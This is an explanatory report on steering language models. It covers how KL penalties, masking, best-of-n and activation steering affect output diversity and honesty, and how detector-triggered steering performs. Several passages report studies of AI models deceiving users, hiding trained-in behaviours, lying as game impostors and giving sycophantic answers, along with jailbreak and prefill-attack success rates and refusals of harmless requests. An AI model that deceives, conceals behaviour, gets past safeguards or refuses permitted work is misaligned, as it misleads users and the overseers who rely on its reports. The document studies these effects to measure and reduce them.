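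The diversity score that Entesari and colleagues reported for MISVO measures only the variety of wording within each answer. For sequences of two, three and four tokens, it calculates the share that are distinct, then multiplies the three shares. If each word is a token, "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the rug" has 8 distinct sequences of each length, out of 12, 11 and 10, so it scores 0.39. A model that gave the same unrepetitive answer a thousand times would score 1. With LFM2.5-1.2B on open-ended prompts, MISVO scored 0.72 and best-of-n 0.69. Entesari and colleagues caution that the score doesn't show closeness to the reference model, and MISVO's measured deviation was large.

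Measuring variety among answers requires many answers to the same prompt. One can group them by meaning and compute the effective number of groups, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. Three equally common groups give 3, while shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent give 1.9. One can also average the distances between numerical representations of the answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary quality checks miss a loss of variety because, when a model settles on a few high-scoring outputs, each one passes.

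### What each method does to the odds

When two outputs both meet the goal, comparing the odds between them before and after steering shows whether the method narrows the choice more than the goal requires.

| Method | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Reference odds |
| KL penalty (ideal solution) | Reference odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B)/λ) |
| Best-of-n (long answers) | Reference odds × (reward rank of A / reward rank of B)ⁿ⁻¹ |
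| Masking | Reference odds × (allowed share for B / allowed share for A) |

Ranks run from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. An output's "allowed share" is the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed at each step, multiplied together across all steps.

With a KL penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the penalty weight, but even a small difference in reward can change the odds greatly. At a weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, so two answers that were equally likely end up at about 20 to 1 in favor of the one with the higher reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that developers commonly train with a weight of 0.001. At that weight, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

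Mild steering can increase variety, however, if the better answers were rare to begin with. In the earlier example, where the rarest of three outputs had the highest reward, lowering the penalty weight first increases variety and then reduces it:

| Penalty weight λ | No steering | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of outputs | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1 |

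Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not the size of the gaps. If a model has two equally likely answers and one scores 0.001 higher, best-of-16 returns the higher-scoring one 65,535 times out of 65,536. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would leave the odds at 1.01 to 1. Best-of-n can therefore turn a slight bias in the reward model, perhaps towards longer answers, into a strong bias in the output. For long answers, about 81 per cent of what best-of-16 returns comes from the top tenth by reward.

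Masking can raise the probability of outputs that the reference model would rarely write. In the example with 17 valid strings, the closest valid distribution has an effective number of outputs of 17. Masking reduces this to 8 because it gives 00000 half of the probability. In the online shop, masking made the choice between shoes and gloves more even, but it did so by making gloves more likely for a customer who wanted shoes. Higher variety therefore does not prove that a method has stayed close to the reference model.

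Adding a vector to the hidden states does not change the odds between whole outputs in such a simple way, but adding a very large one also makes answers to different prompts more alike.

### Tests on code and molecules

Fuzzing is a useful test of variety because a hundred similar files mostly exercise the same parts of a program. Parys and colleagues generated 100 XML files with each method and ran a fuzzer on them for an hour, five times. The fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code with files from CARS, which samples exactly from the closest valid distribution, compared with 7,965 for the Markov chain method and 7,115 for masking. On JSON files, CARS also covered about 12 per cent more code than masking.

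In the experiments by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, files from the best Markov chain variant reached 12.8 per cent of the branches in an XML program, compared with 10.7 per cent for masking. This took ten revision steps per file, and two steps did little better than masking. On the SQL program, a tool that writes random files from the grammar without a language model had the lowest coverage. Random files are presumably varied, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough for high coverage. The study used one model and two programs, with one prompt per program.

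The molecule results are much less clear. Parys and colleagues used chemical fingerprints to measure how different the molecules were from one another on average. CARS scored 0.85 and masking 0.82, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05. Three other exact methods scored between 0.82 and 0.83, so methods that sample from the same distribution differ by as much as CARS and masking do. Masking did worse on quality. Software could read 70 per cent of its molecules, compared with 87 per cent for CARS, though these figures also varied considerably between trials.

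The text-to-SQL test measured only whether queries returned the right result, so CARS's advantage there is not evidence of greater diversity.

### Why training settles on a few answers

Developers often train models on problems where a program can check the answer, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained this way often solve more problems than before on the first attempt, but fewer than before when allowed several attempts.

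Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time. In ten attempts at either problem, it has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once. If training makes the model always solve the first problem and never the second, its average single-attempt accuracy rises to 50 per cent, but its average ten-attempt success rate falls from 97 to 50 per cent.

The odds formula doesn't predict any narrowing among correct answers to the same problem, since they all have the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an explanation for why they can still narrow. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the closest valid distribution, which keeps the reference odds between all correct answers. But the model may be unable to represent that distribution. Learning to repeat one correct answer is much easier and gets nearly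 the full reward.

One of Dymetman's examples compares two candidate models. The first gives valid outputs 93 per cent of the time and is close to the ideal distribution. The second gives valid outputs 98 per cent of the time, but it gives the same output 88 per cent of the time. With these probabilities, the second model has the better total score when the weight on the KL penalty is below about 0.064, because its extra five percentage points of validity then outweigh its much larger penalty.

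Dymetman also trained a tiny model to write three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and rewarded it when the first and last digits matched. The model based the third digit only on the second, so it could not learn the rule properly. The closest valid distribution has about 7.4 effective outputs.

| Penalty weight | Effective number of outputs | Probability of 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 63% |
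| 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 99.6% |

The same tiny model could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution, but keeping that variety would have meant giving up most of the benefit of training. The version that best covered all the valid strings followed the rule only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar collapse in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. In most of these runs the number was 1, which the reference model already preferred.

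They argue that such collapse follows from the objective itself, because equal rewards never make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. This explains why the model would keep preferring 1, but not why it would almost entirely stop giving 2, unless the reference model hardly ever gave it. It also doesn't explain the runs that settled on 2. The training process must also contribute. Dymetman found that with a weak penalty, even a tiny model able to represent the ideal distribution could collapse during training.

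Other researchers give different causes for the collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to minimising reverse KL, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to maximising average reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because it keeps every output's probability above zero. The ideal solution does have this property, but an output with odds of 1 to 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

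### Proposed remedies

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), picks a good answer that the reference model finds likely and gives every other good answer a bonus for being rarer. The bonus is λ times the logarithm of the picked answer's reference probability divided by the other answer's. With λ = 0.1, an answer 20 times rarer than the picked one gets an extra 0.3, which makes the two equally likely in the ideal solution.

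In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both almost equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and compared MARA with two standard training methods, RLOO and GRPO. A different reward model from the one used in training scored the answers:

| | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
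| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 | 0.413 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 | 0.514 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 | 0.497 |
| MARA, KL(Q\|\|P) penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 | 0.543 |
| MARA, KL(P\|\|Q) penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 | 0.568 |

All four training methods increased the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning, and MARA did not reverse that reduction. MARA produced more distinct kinds of answer, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so most of the differences on this measure could be chance. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the usual method, with about the same structural variety.

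MARA also no longer guarantees the least change from the reference model. If one of two good answers is 20 times as likely as the other under the reference model, making them equally likely adds 0.85 nats to the smallest KL needed to give only good answers. Because MARA gives the largest bonuses to the answers least likely under the reference model, a reward model that overrates strange text could do more damage with MARA than without it.

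Li and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL divergence with other measures, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the KL penalty still never makes a rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. Dymetman favours minimising the KL divergence from the closest valid distribution to the model, which penalises the model for every valid output it neglects. This aims to keep the relative odds the reference model gives to valid answers rather than make them equally common.

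### Similarity across users and models

Even if each model varies its answers, people may still get similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, alongside many rarer images. The effective number of images was 6.2, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, it was 1.9. The two-cluster description seems to be wrong, but the answers do concentrate on one image.

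How alarming this similarity is depends on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* counted two answers as very similar if their numerical representations had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and 61 per cent of pairs did in one test. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which almost never exceed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Of these pairs, 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

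Neither paper has a human baseline, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. People might also choose the river often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. The figures are for models as their developers released them, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from steering or training.

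Changing the prompt can restore some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers' representations went from varying in about 44 independent directions to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so the prompt seems to have changed the wording more than the ideas. The researchers did not measure whether the metaphors were good.

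### Useful narrowing or loss

People who steer a model may want less variety. A model that stops giving wrong answers has a narrower range of outputs but has lost nothing useful. Comparing the diversity of a steered model with that of the unsteered one will therefore overstate the loss of useful variety.

For a hard constraint, the fair baseline is rejection sampling. In the 17-string example, the constraint itself reduces the effective number of outputs from 32 to 17, and masking further reduces it to 8 as a side effect. If valid outputs are too rare for rejection sampling, CARS may be able to provide the baseline.

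For a soft goal, one can set a minimum quality, discard the answers from both models that fall below it, and compare equal numbers of the rest. *Forty Shades of Blue* applies a similar rule in training by rewarding variety only above a quality threshold based on the reference model. Without such a threshold, a model can appear more diverse by switching languages or adding irrelevant text. The reward model that guided the steering should not judge quality, because the steering was designed to favour answers it rates highly.

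A fall in multi-attempt success is strong evidence of real loss, because correct solutions have become harder to find. Open-ended writing has no such test, and the right amount of variety depends on who uses the answers. Patients who ask about the safe dose of a medicine should all get the same advice. Someone who asks for twenty product names needs variety within one batch. A teacher whose thirty pupils each ask for an essay idea needs variety across users. Each pupil sees only one good idea, so a lack of variety would show only when all thirty ideas were compared.

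## What small interventions do to honesty

Steered text can be fluent and varied and still mislead readers. It may include claims that would not appear in the reference model's output, or omit expressions of doubt that would. Steering towards another goal, such as less bias, may also change how truthful the model is. Readers usually cannot tell that anyone altered the output.

Any of these problems can occur even when the deviation is small. As in the mushroom example, reversing a warning can add no more KL divergence than a few dozen harmless style changes.

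### Changing what the text claims

Steering only for tone can also change the content, because the same words often carry both. Suppose a model summarising an inspection gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" 0.1 after "The bridge is". A filter that blocks negative words leaves only "safe", which reverses the inspector's finding. Yet the KL divergence from the original distribution is 2.3 nats, the lowest possible for any distribution that avoids "unsafe".

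A person who had to sound positive about an unsafe bridge could write that repairs would make it safe. A token mask cannot guide the model toward such a rewording, because it only removes tokens at the current position. Rejecting whole outputs would work better if the classifier accepts bad news in a constructive tone.

In a 2025 paper on their sentiment filter, Miyaoka and Inoue of Keio University print Llama 3 8B's continuations of the opening "I agree with you on". Without the filter, the model agreed on "that part" and then expressed a worry. With the strictest filter, it agreed on "almost every point". Two of the milder settings produced agreement on "this one", which is no stronger than the unfiltered version. Each setting has only one sample, drawn separately at random, so the differences may be due to chance.

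The 2024 paper prints four samples per setting. The prompt tells someone that everyone expects them to become a good researcher, and ends with "but". All four unfiltered continuations express some reservation, such as that the person's research is still in its infancy. With a fairly strict filter, two of the four offer praise instead. One says the person is already a good researcher, and the other calls them "cute and charming as a lecturer". Under the milder blocklist, one sample still calls the person's work "too tiny", even though the classifier had scored that text as positive. The filter therefore doesn't reliably remove criticism either.

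These texts continue invented remarks, so there was no true assessment for the filter to distort. In a reference letter or a peer review, the same shift from reservation to praise would mislead the reader. Measuring how often this shift happens would require generating many texts from each opening, with and without the filter, and comparing the claims in them.

### Removing doubt

Suppose a model answers a question with "I do not know" 70 per cent of the time, A 20 per cent and B 10 per cent. A program that needs a machine-readable answer then restricts the model to A or B.

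| | "I do not know" | A | B | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only A or B allowed | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Only A or B allowed, always the likelier one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Best-of-4, with a reward for any direct answer | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The second row shows the least-change answer. Miyaoka and Inoue's theorem on masking applies to it, and rejection sampling would give the same result. A is still twice as likely as B, as it was in the reference model. But someone who asks the question ten times will see A about seven times and may conclude that the model is fairly sure, although the unsteered model would have chosen A only twice.

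The number of errors also rises. If the model is right half the time when it picks an answer, then on 100 questions like this one, the reference model answers 30 and gets 15 wrong. With the required format, the model answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong.

A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the constraint itself causes the loss. If the format also allows "unknown", the program can record the model's answer without changing its probabilities. If the format is fixed, the program can add up the probabilities of the allowed answers, which total 0.3 in this case, and leave the field blank if the total is low. A low total is an imperfect warning, because a model that puts 0.7 on "The" may be about to write "The answer is A". The program therefore also has to check what the model would have written after the blocked tokens.

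Soft goals can also remove expressions of doubt. In the last row of the table, the reward model scores any direct answer above an admission of ignorance. Best-of-4 therefore returns "I do not know" only when all four samples are that answer, which happens 24 per cent of the time. With 16 samples, this falls to 0.3 per cent. Some methods reduce doubt on purpose, as VERS does in the answers of reasoning models. This makes the text easier to read if the doubts were needless, but the reader loses a warning if they were justified.

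### Steering for one thing and changing another

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured how steering a model for one purpose changes its other behaviors. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to make the models comply with harmful requests, to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or to reduce bias. They tested the steered models on 17 datasets, several of which bear on honesty. In one, the model must choose between a true statement and a common misconception. Another tests for sycophancy (agreeing uncritically with the user), and another tests whether the model quietly shifts an opinion when it has to rephrase it.

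The "entanglement" score summarises the side effects as the root mean square change across the datasets that the steering did not target. If the scores on three of these datasets change by 0, 0 and 12 points, the entanglement is 6.9. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline.

Social behaviours, including sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed most. Average entanglement for the most affected group of behaviours exceeded 10 per cent on Llama and was around 5 per cent on the other models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2 per cent. Testing only reasoning would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

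The direction of steering's effects on honesty was hard to predict. Steering models to comply with harmful requests made them more sycophantic, but one method also made Llama and Qwen less likely to shift an opinion when rephrasing it. Steering against bias changed the hallucination rates of Gemma and Qwen unpredictably.

Even steering aimed at hallucination did not reliably reduce it. On Gemma, four of the five methods had a negative ratio of effectiveness to entanglement. Entanglement cannot be negative, so those methods must have made hallucination worse on average. On Llama, two methods that targeted unsupported facts improved accuracy by 50 per cent. One of them reduced the number of answers that contradicted a supplied text, but the other increased it.

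Limiting KL divergence prevented a good part of the side effects. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected steering directions that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Without this check, steering for harmfulness and hallucination was at least as effective, but entanglement rose sharply, often more than doubling. The changes described above are those that remained with the check or that appeared under other settings.

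The unintended effect of steering can be larger than the intended one. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid this difference. This is worrying because most models people use are fine-tuned.

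The paper suggests that side effects occur because fine-tuning concentrates hidden states along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) likewise attributes side effects to parts of the hidden-state space that several behaviours share. For example, if the directions for bias and truthfulness have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of length 10 along the bias direction also moves the state by 3 along the truthfulness direction.

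### A failure that ordinary tests miss

Developers sometimes steer models to rely more on documents the user supplies. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested this with five steering methods on four models. One of the test questions is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the model receives an altered document that names Duke, and steering counts as successful if the model answers "Duke".

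They then asked questions with no document and with a distracting document, such as a statement that Kentucky won in 1996. In both cases, the model should give the original answer. The table shows percentages before steering and the range across the five methods afterwards.

| Model | Follows the altered document | Correct with no document | Correct with a distracting document |
|---|---|---|---|
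| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

Steering achieved its goal on every model and mostly preserved accuracy without a document. But accuracy with a distracting document fell by about half on Llama-3.1-8B and by more on the other three. Most of the methods also left MMLU and GSM8K scores roughly unchanged, so the steering would have seemed safe on the usual checks. Goyal and Daumé tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

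The goal itself is also questionable in terms of honesty. A model that answers "Duke" repeats a false statement without mentioning that it would otherwise have answered differently. That is fine if the user wants to know what the document says. For a user who wants to know who won, a better answer would give the document's claim and point out the conflict, but the scoring rewards only the name in the document.

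*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for mild steering. It tested how well a steered base model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions without a document. The pass rate was 31.6 per cent before steering and stayed between 31.2 and 32.4 per cent up to a strength of 25, where the KL divergence at the steered position was 0.117 nats. At a strength of 40, the divergence was 0.303 nats and the pass rate fell to 28.2 per cent. The small changes at strengths up to 25 fit the middle column of the table, where Goyal and Daumé also found little change. The test does not show how well the steered model would answer when given distracting documents.

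Steering a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards. Goyal and Daumé found this when they tested steered models with prompts designed to bypass those safeguards, as did *Steering Externalities*.

Testing for many side effects makes false alarms more likely. With 17 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 58 per cent. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the original and modified models' responses to matched prompts, and controls the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports.

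### Steering towards honesty

Steering can also make a model more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave each model a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw during a code review. The affected user then asked about it. One version of the instructions told the model to report truthfully and the other to deflect. An answer that left out the mistake counted as dishonest, even if every statement in it was true.

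From 50 such scenarios, they trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest hidden states, and used its direction for steering. They compared three kinds of push. The fixed push adds the same vector at every position. The other two act only on states that the classifier places on the dishonest side. The target push moves each of these states to a set point among the honest ones, while the mirror push moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary. Another language model rated the answers to 112 new scenarios from 0 to 100:

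| | Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | Coherence, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | Coherence, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Told to deflect, fixed push | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Told to deflect, target push | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Told to deflect, mirror push | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost honesty, but none matched a model given honest instructions. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that scored best, so these figures may slightly overstate the recovery.

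Part of the effect may come from steering the prompt, which Herbster and colleagues suggest weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts to write. The scores in the table come from steering both the prompt and the answer. When the researchers steered only the answer, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42.

Weaker obedience cannot easily explain another of their results. AuditBench is a set of models, each trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigator program tries to discover by questioning the model. The investigator succeeded in 42 to 44 per cent of cases without steering and in 83 to 91 per cent with the target or mirror push. The concealment was in the models' weights, not in an instruction they could disobey. The steering direction came from the original Llama model and still worked after further training had changed the weights.

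On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, steering raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent. Herbster and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions after training on risky financial advice. The target push raised this version's MASK score from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the original model. Misaligned answers became less frequent but remained common, falling from 40.7 to 24.2 per cent, whereas the original model gave none.

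The loss of competence depended on the kind of push. Llama's MMLU score fell from 82.2 per cent without steering to 78.9 with the mirror push, about 69 with the fixed push and 65.8 with the target push. The target push lowered the score most because many hidden states from ordinary questions fall slightly on the dishonest side of Llama's boundary. If a state lies 0.1 units on the wrong side and the target is 5 units on the right side, the target push moves the state 5.1 units. The mirror push, at the strength used for Llama, moves it eight times its distance from the boundary, or 0.8 units. The smallest push that corrects the state would be 0.1 units, so neither method makes the least change. The target push did not reduce Qwen's competence in this way.

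In the game Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors, who must lie to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target push and to 80 per cent with the mirror push. They attribute this to honesty, since they found that neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But the target push lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of those impostors may have lost because they played badly. The mirror push result is more convincing evidence that honesty made the difference.

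A model that follows an instruction to deceive is a bad reference model. Herbster and colleagues instead used the same model with honest instructions, which is a much better standard.

### Open refusal or silent alteration

When a goal rules out the answer that a model would normally give, the system can refuse openly or give a different answer without saying so. A KL penalty tends to favour the second. In the bridge example, suppose that the 0.1 for "safe" was 0.099 for "safe" and 0.001 for declining to comment. If the filter accepts both, it will write "safe" 99 per cent of the time and decline 1 per cent of the time. Always declining would diverge from the reference model by 6.9 nats, compared with 2.3 for the filter. The false statement is more common because the reference model was more likely to write it. A developer who prefers a refusal has to make that part of the goal, for example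 by forbidding claims that contradict the inspector's report.

There is a reasonable case for changing a model's output without telling the reader. Miyaoka and Inoue considered stopping the model as soon as its text became undesirable, but rejected the idea because it would waste the model's abilities. Models also refuse harmless requests, and Goyal and Daumé give the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Notifying the reader of every correction would be useless, because even a mild token filter can block hundreds of tokens in a short text. If a filter only closes a bracket or replaces a swear word, the reader loses nothing by not knowing.

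Open refusal is better than silent alteration when the alteration would change a claim or hide a doubt. The reader of the bridge summary can ask someone else if the system declines to answer, but has no reason to if told that the bridge is safe. Refusals are also easy to count, so a developer can see that a filter is too strict, whereas silent substitutions may go unnoticed for a long time. However, refusals can show an attacker where the limits are, and they leave a person with an urgent question without help.

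In many cases the system can do something in between, such as give an answer with a note that it removed part of it. The steering software should add this note, because the model may have no record of the change. After a token mask acts, the prefix contains only the tokens that the program chose, and the model continues from them as it would from any other text. Steering hidden states may leave more of a trace. Llama-3.3-70B occasionally interrupted itself when McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic, though it may have detected only that the text had gone off topic, and not that someone had steered it.

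A general notice, for instance that an assistant avoids negative language, is easy to provide, but readers can't tell from it which answers the steering changed. Who receives the notice also matters. If a company instructs its assistant to hide a mistake and honesty steering overrides the instruction, the customer gets the truth, but the company doesn't know that steering changed the answer.

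## Choosing a method, setting its strength and checking the result

Five questions narrow the choice of method. Is the goal a hard constraint or a matter of degree? Can a program check it on unfinished text? How often does the reference model already meet it? Which parts of the model can we access? How long can the user wait?

| Method | Goal | Check on unfinished text | Success rate needed in the reference model | Access | Delay |
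|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Degree | No | Any | Input | Almost none |
| Rejection sampling | Hard | No | High | Outputs | One full answer per draw |
| Masking | Hard | Yes | Any, but rare valid endings can distort the output | Token probabilities | Slight |
| CARS | Hard | Yes | Moderate | Token probabilities | A few draws, sometimes hundreds |
| Best-of-n | Degree | No | About one in n | Outputs | n answers |
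| Prefix scorer | Degree | Yes | Any | Token probabilities | Slight |
| Barrier filter | Degree | Yes | Any | Hidden states | Slight |
| MISVO | Degree | No | Low | Last hidden state | Hundreds of answers |
| Training with a KL penalty | Degree | No | Low | Weights | None after training |
| Rollback | Hard, up to a retry limit | Yes | High | Control of generation | Some text held back |

Testing about 200 outputs from the reference model gives an estimate of the success rate. If half pass, seven further draws will include a valid output 99 per cent of the time. If a tenth pass, it takes 44 draws to reach the same probability. If none pass, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, and plain rejection will be too slow for most uses. Drawing outputs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

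Some goals need two methods. If code must compile and should also be readable, one can mask tokens or reject outputs to ensure that it compiles, then use best-of-n to pick the most readable of the valid programs. MISVO, from Entesari and colleagues, runs a new search for every prompt, so it suits a few valuable answers better than a busy chat service. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends changing the weights for strong, persistent control, and steering at run time when low cost and easy deployment matter more.

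Prompting should usually be the baseline. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. No method that steers hidden states made the models express a target concept more strongly than a good prompt did without causing larger side effects on average across eleven measures.

However, concepts are easy to ask for, and prompts can do worse on other goals. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) told Llama-2-7B-chat to treat instructions with suspicion. The share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that succeeded fell from 20.3 to 11.6 per cent. But the model also refused many harmless requests, and its score on MT-Bench, which tests helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.53 to 3.54 out of 10.

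### Steering only when a detector fires

A detector lets us leave most responses alone. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses, of which 100 are bad. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

| | Steered | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless responses | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 |

About 95 per cent of the interventions are unneeded, because harmless responses are much more common than bad ones. If 10,000 of the responses were bad, the same detector would intervene 11,300 times, and only 16 per cent of them would be unneeded. A test set full of attacks therefore makes a detector look much more precise than it will be in ordinary use.

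Now suppose that the push ruins a quarter of the harmless responses it touches. A constant push would ruin about 25,000 responses, and the triggered push about 500, or five for every bad response caught. Those 500 are only 0.5 per cent of the harmless traffic, so the loss would probably not show up on a benchmark of a few hundred questions. We need to measure the damage among the false alarms separately, then multiply it by the false-alarm rate to get the damage across all harmless traffic.

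The main alternative to a triggered push is a small constant one. The damage from weak steering grows roughly with the square of its strength, as explained earlier. The triggered push affects one harmless response in 50, so a constant push would have to be about seven times weaker to do the same total damage, and its effect on bad responses would be roughly seven times weaker too. A constant push makes more sense if bad responses are common, if no good detector exists, or if the push does almost no damage at the strength required.

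Contrastive decoding lowers the logits of tokens that an unsafe model favours. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) compared applying it constantly with applying it only when a detector triggered it. Without steering, 12.28 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's responses were harmful. At full strength, the constant version reduced this to 6.55 per cent, but its responses almost never beat GPT-4o's on quality. The triggered version reduced harmful responses to 4.57 per cent and won 49.63 per cent of the quality comparisons. It could also check its corrections and try again up to five times, so the improvement did not come from triggering alone. With a gentler method, triggering raised the win rate only from 53.12 to 56.20 per cent.

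False alarms also tend to fall on particular users. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger the detector every day. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested this kind of failure by collecting harmful requests that each model had actually answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours that shared its structure or its key words. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

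| Method | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless neighbours | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Constant push | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| CAST, which steers only when hidden states match a pattern | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| AdaSteer, which adapts the strength to signs of harm | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| AlphaSteer, which learns a push meant to spare harmless requests | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

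CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but made the model refuse about a quarter more of the harmless neighbours. MMLU questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they hardly test the detector. The neighbours are deliberately difficult, and the model will refuse them much more often than everyday requests, so a developer needs both figures.

Small tests can also make a detector look perfect. In experiments by Stickland and colleagues, a simple classifier on the hidden states flagged 20 per cent of the harmless MT-Bench requests, while a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, flagged none. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and a detector with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would flag none of them about one time in five.

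### Training the model to tolerate the push

KL-then-steer, which Stickland and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that steering does less damage to its answers to harmless requests. Each training step usually starts by building a steering vector from a few pairs of sentences, one about something unpleasant, such as crime, and the other about something harmless, such as tennis. The program adds this vector at a random strength while the model processes an ordinary question, then adjusts the weights to reduce the KL divergence between the steered model and the original, unsteered one. Some steps leave out the vector so that the model also keeps working without steering.

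Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, though the training might have been expected to make it useless. They think this is because jailbreaks differ from the ordinary questions used in training. In the table, a prefill attack starts the model's answer with harmful text and lets the model continue.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
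|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
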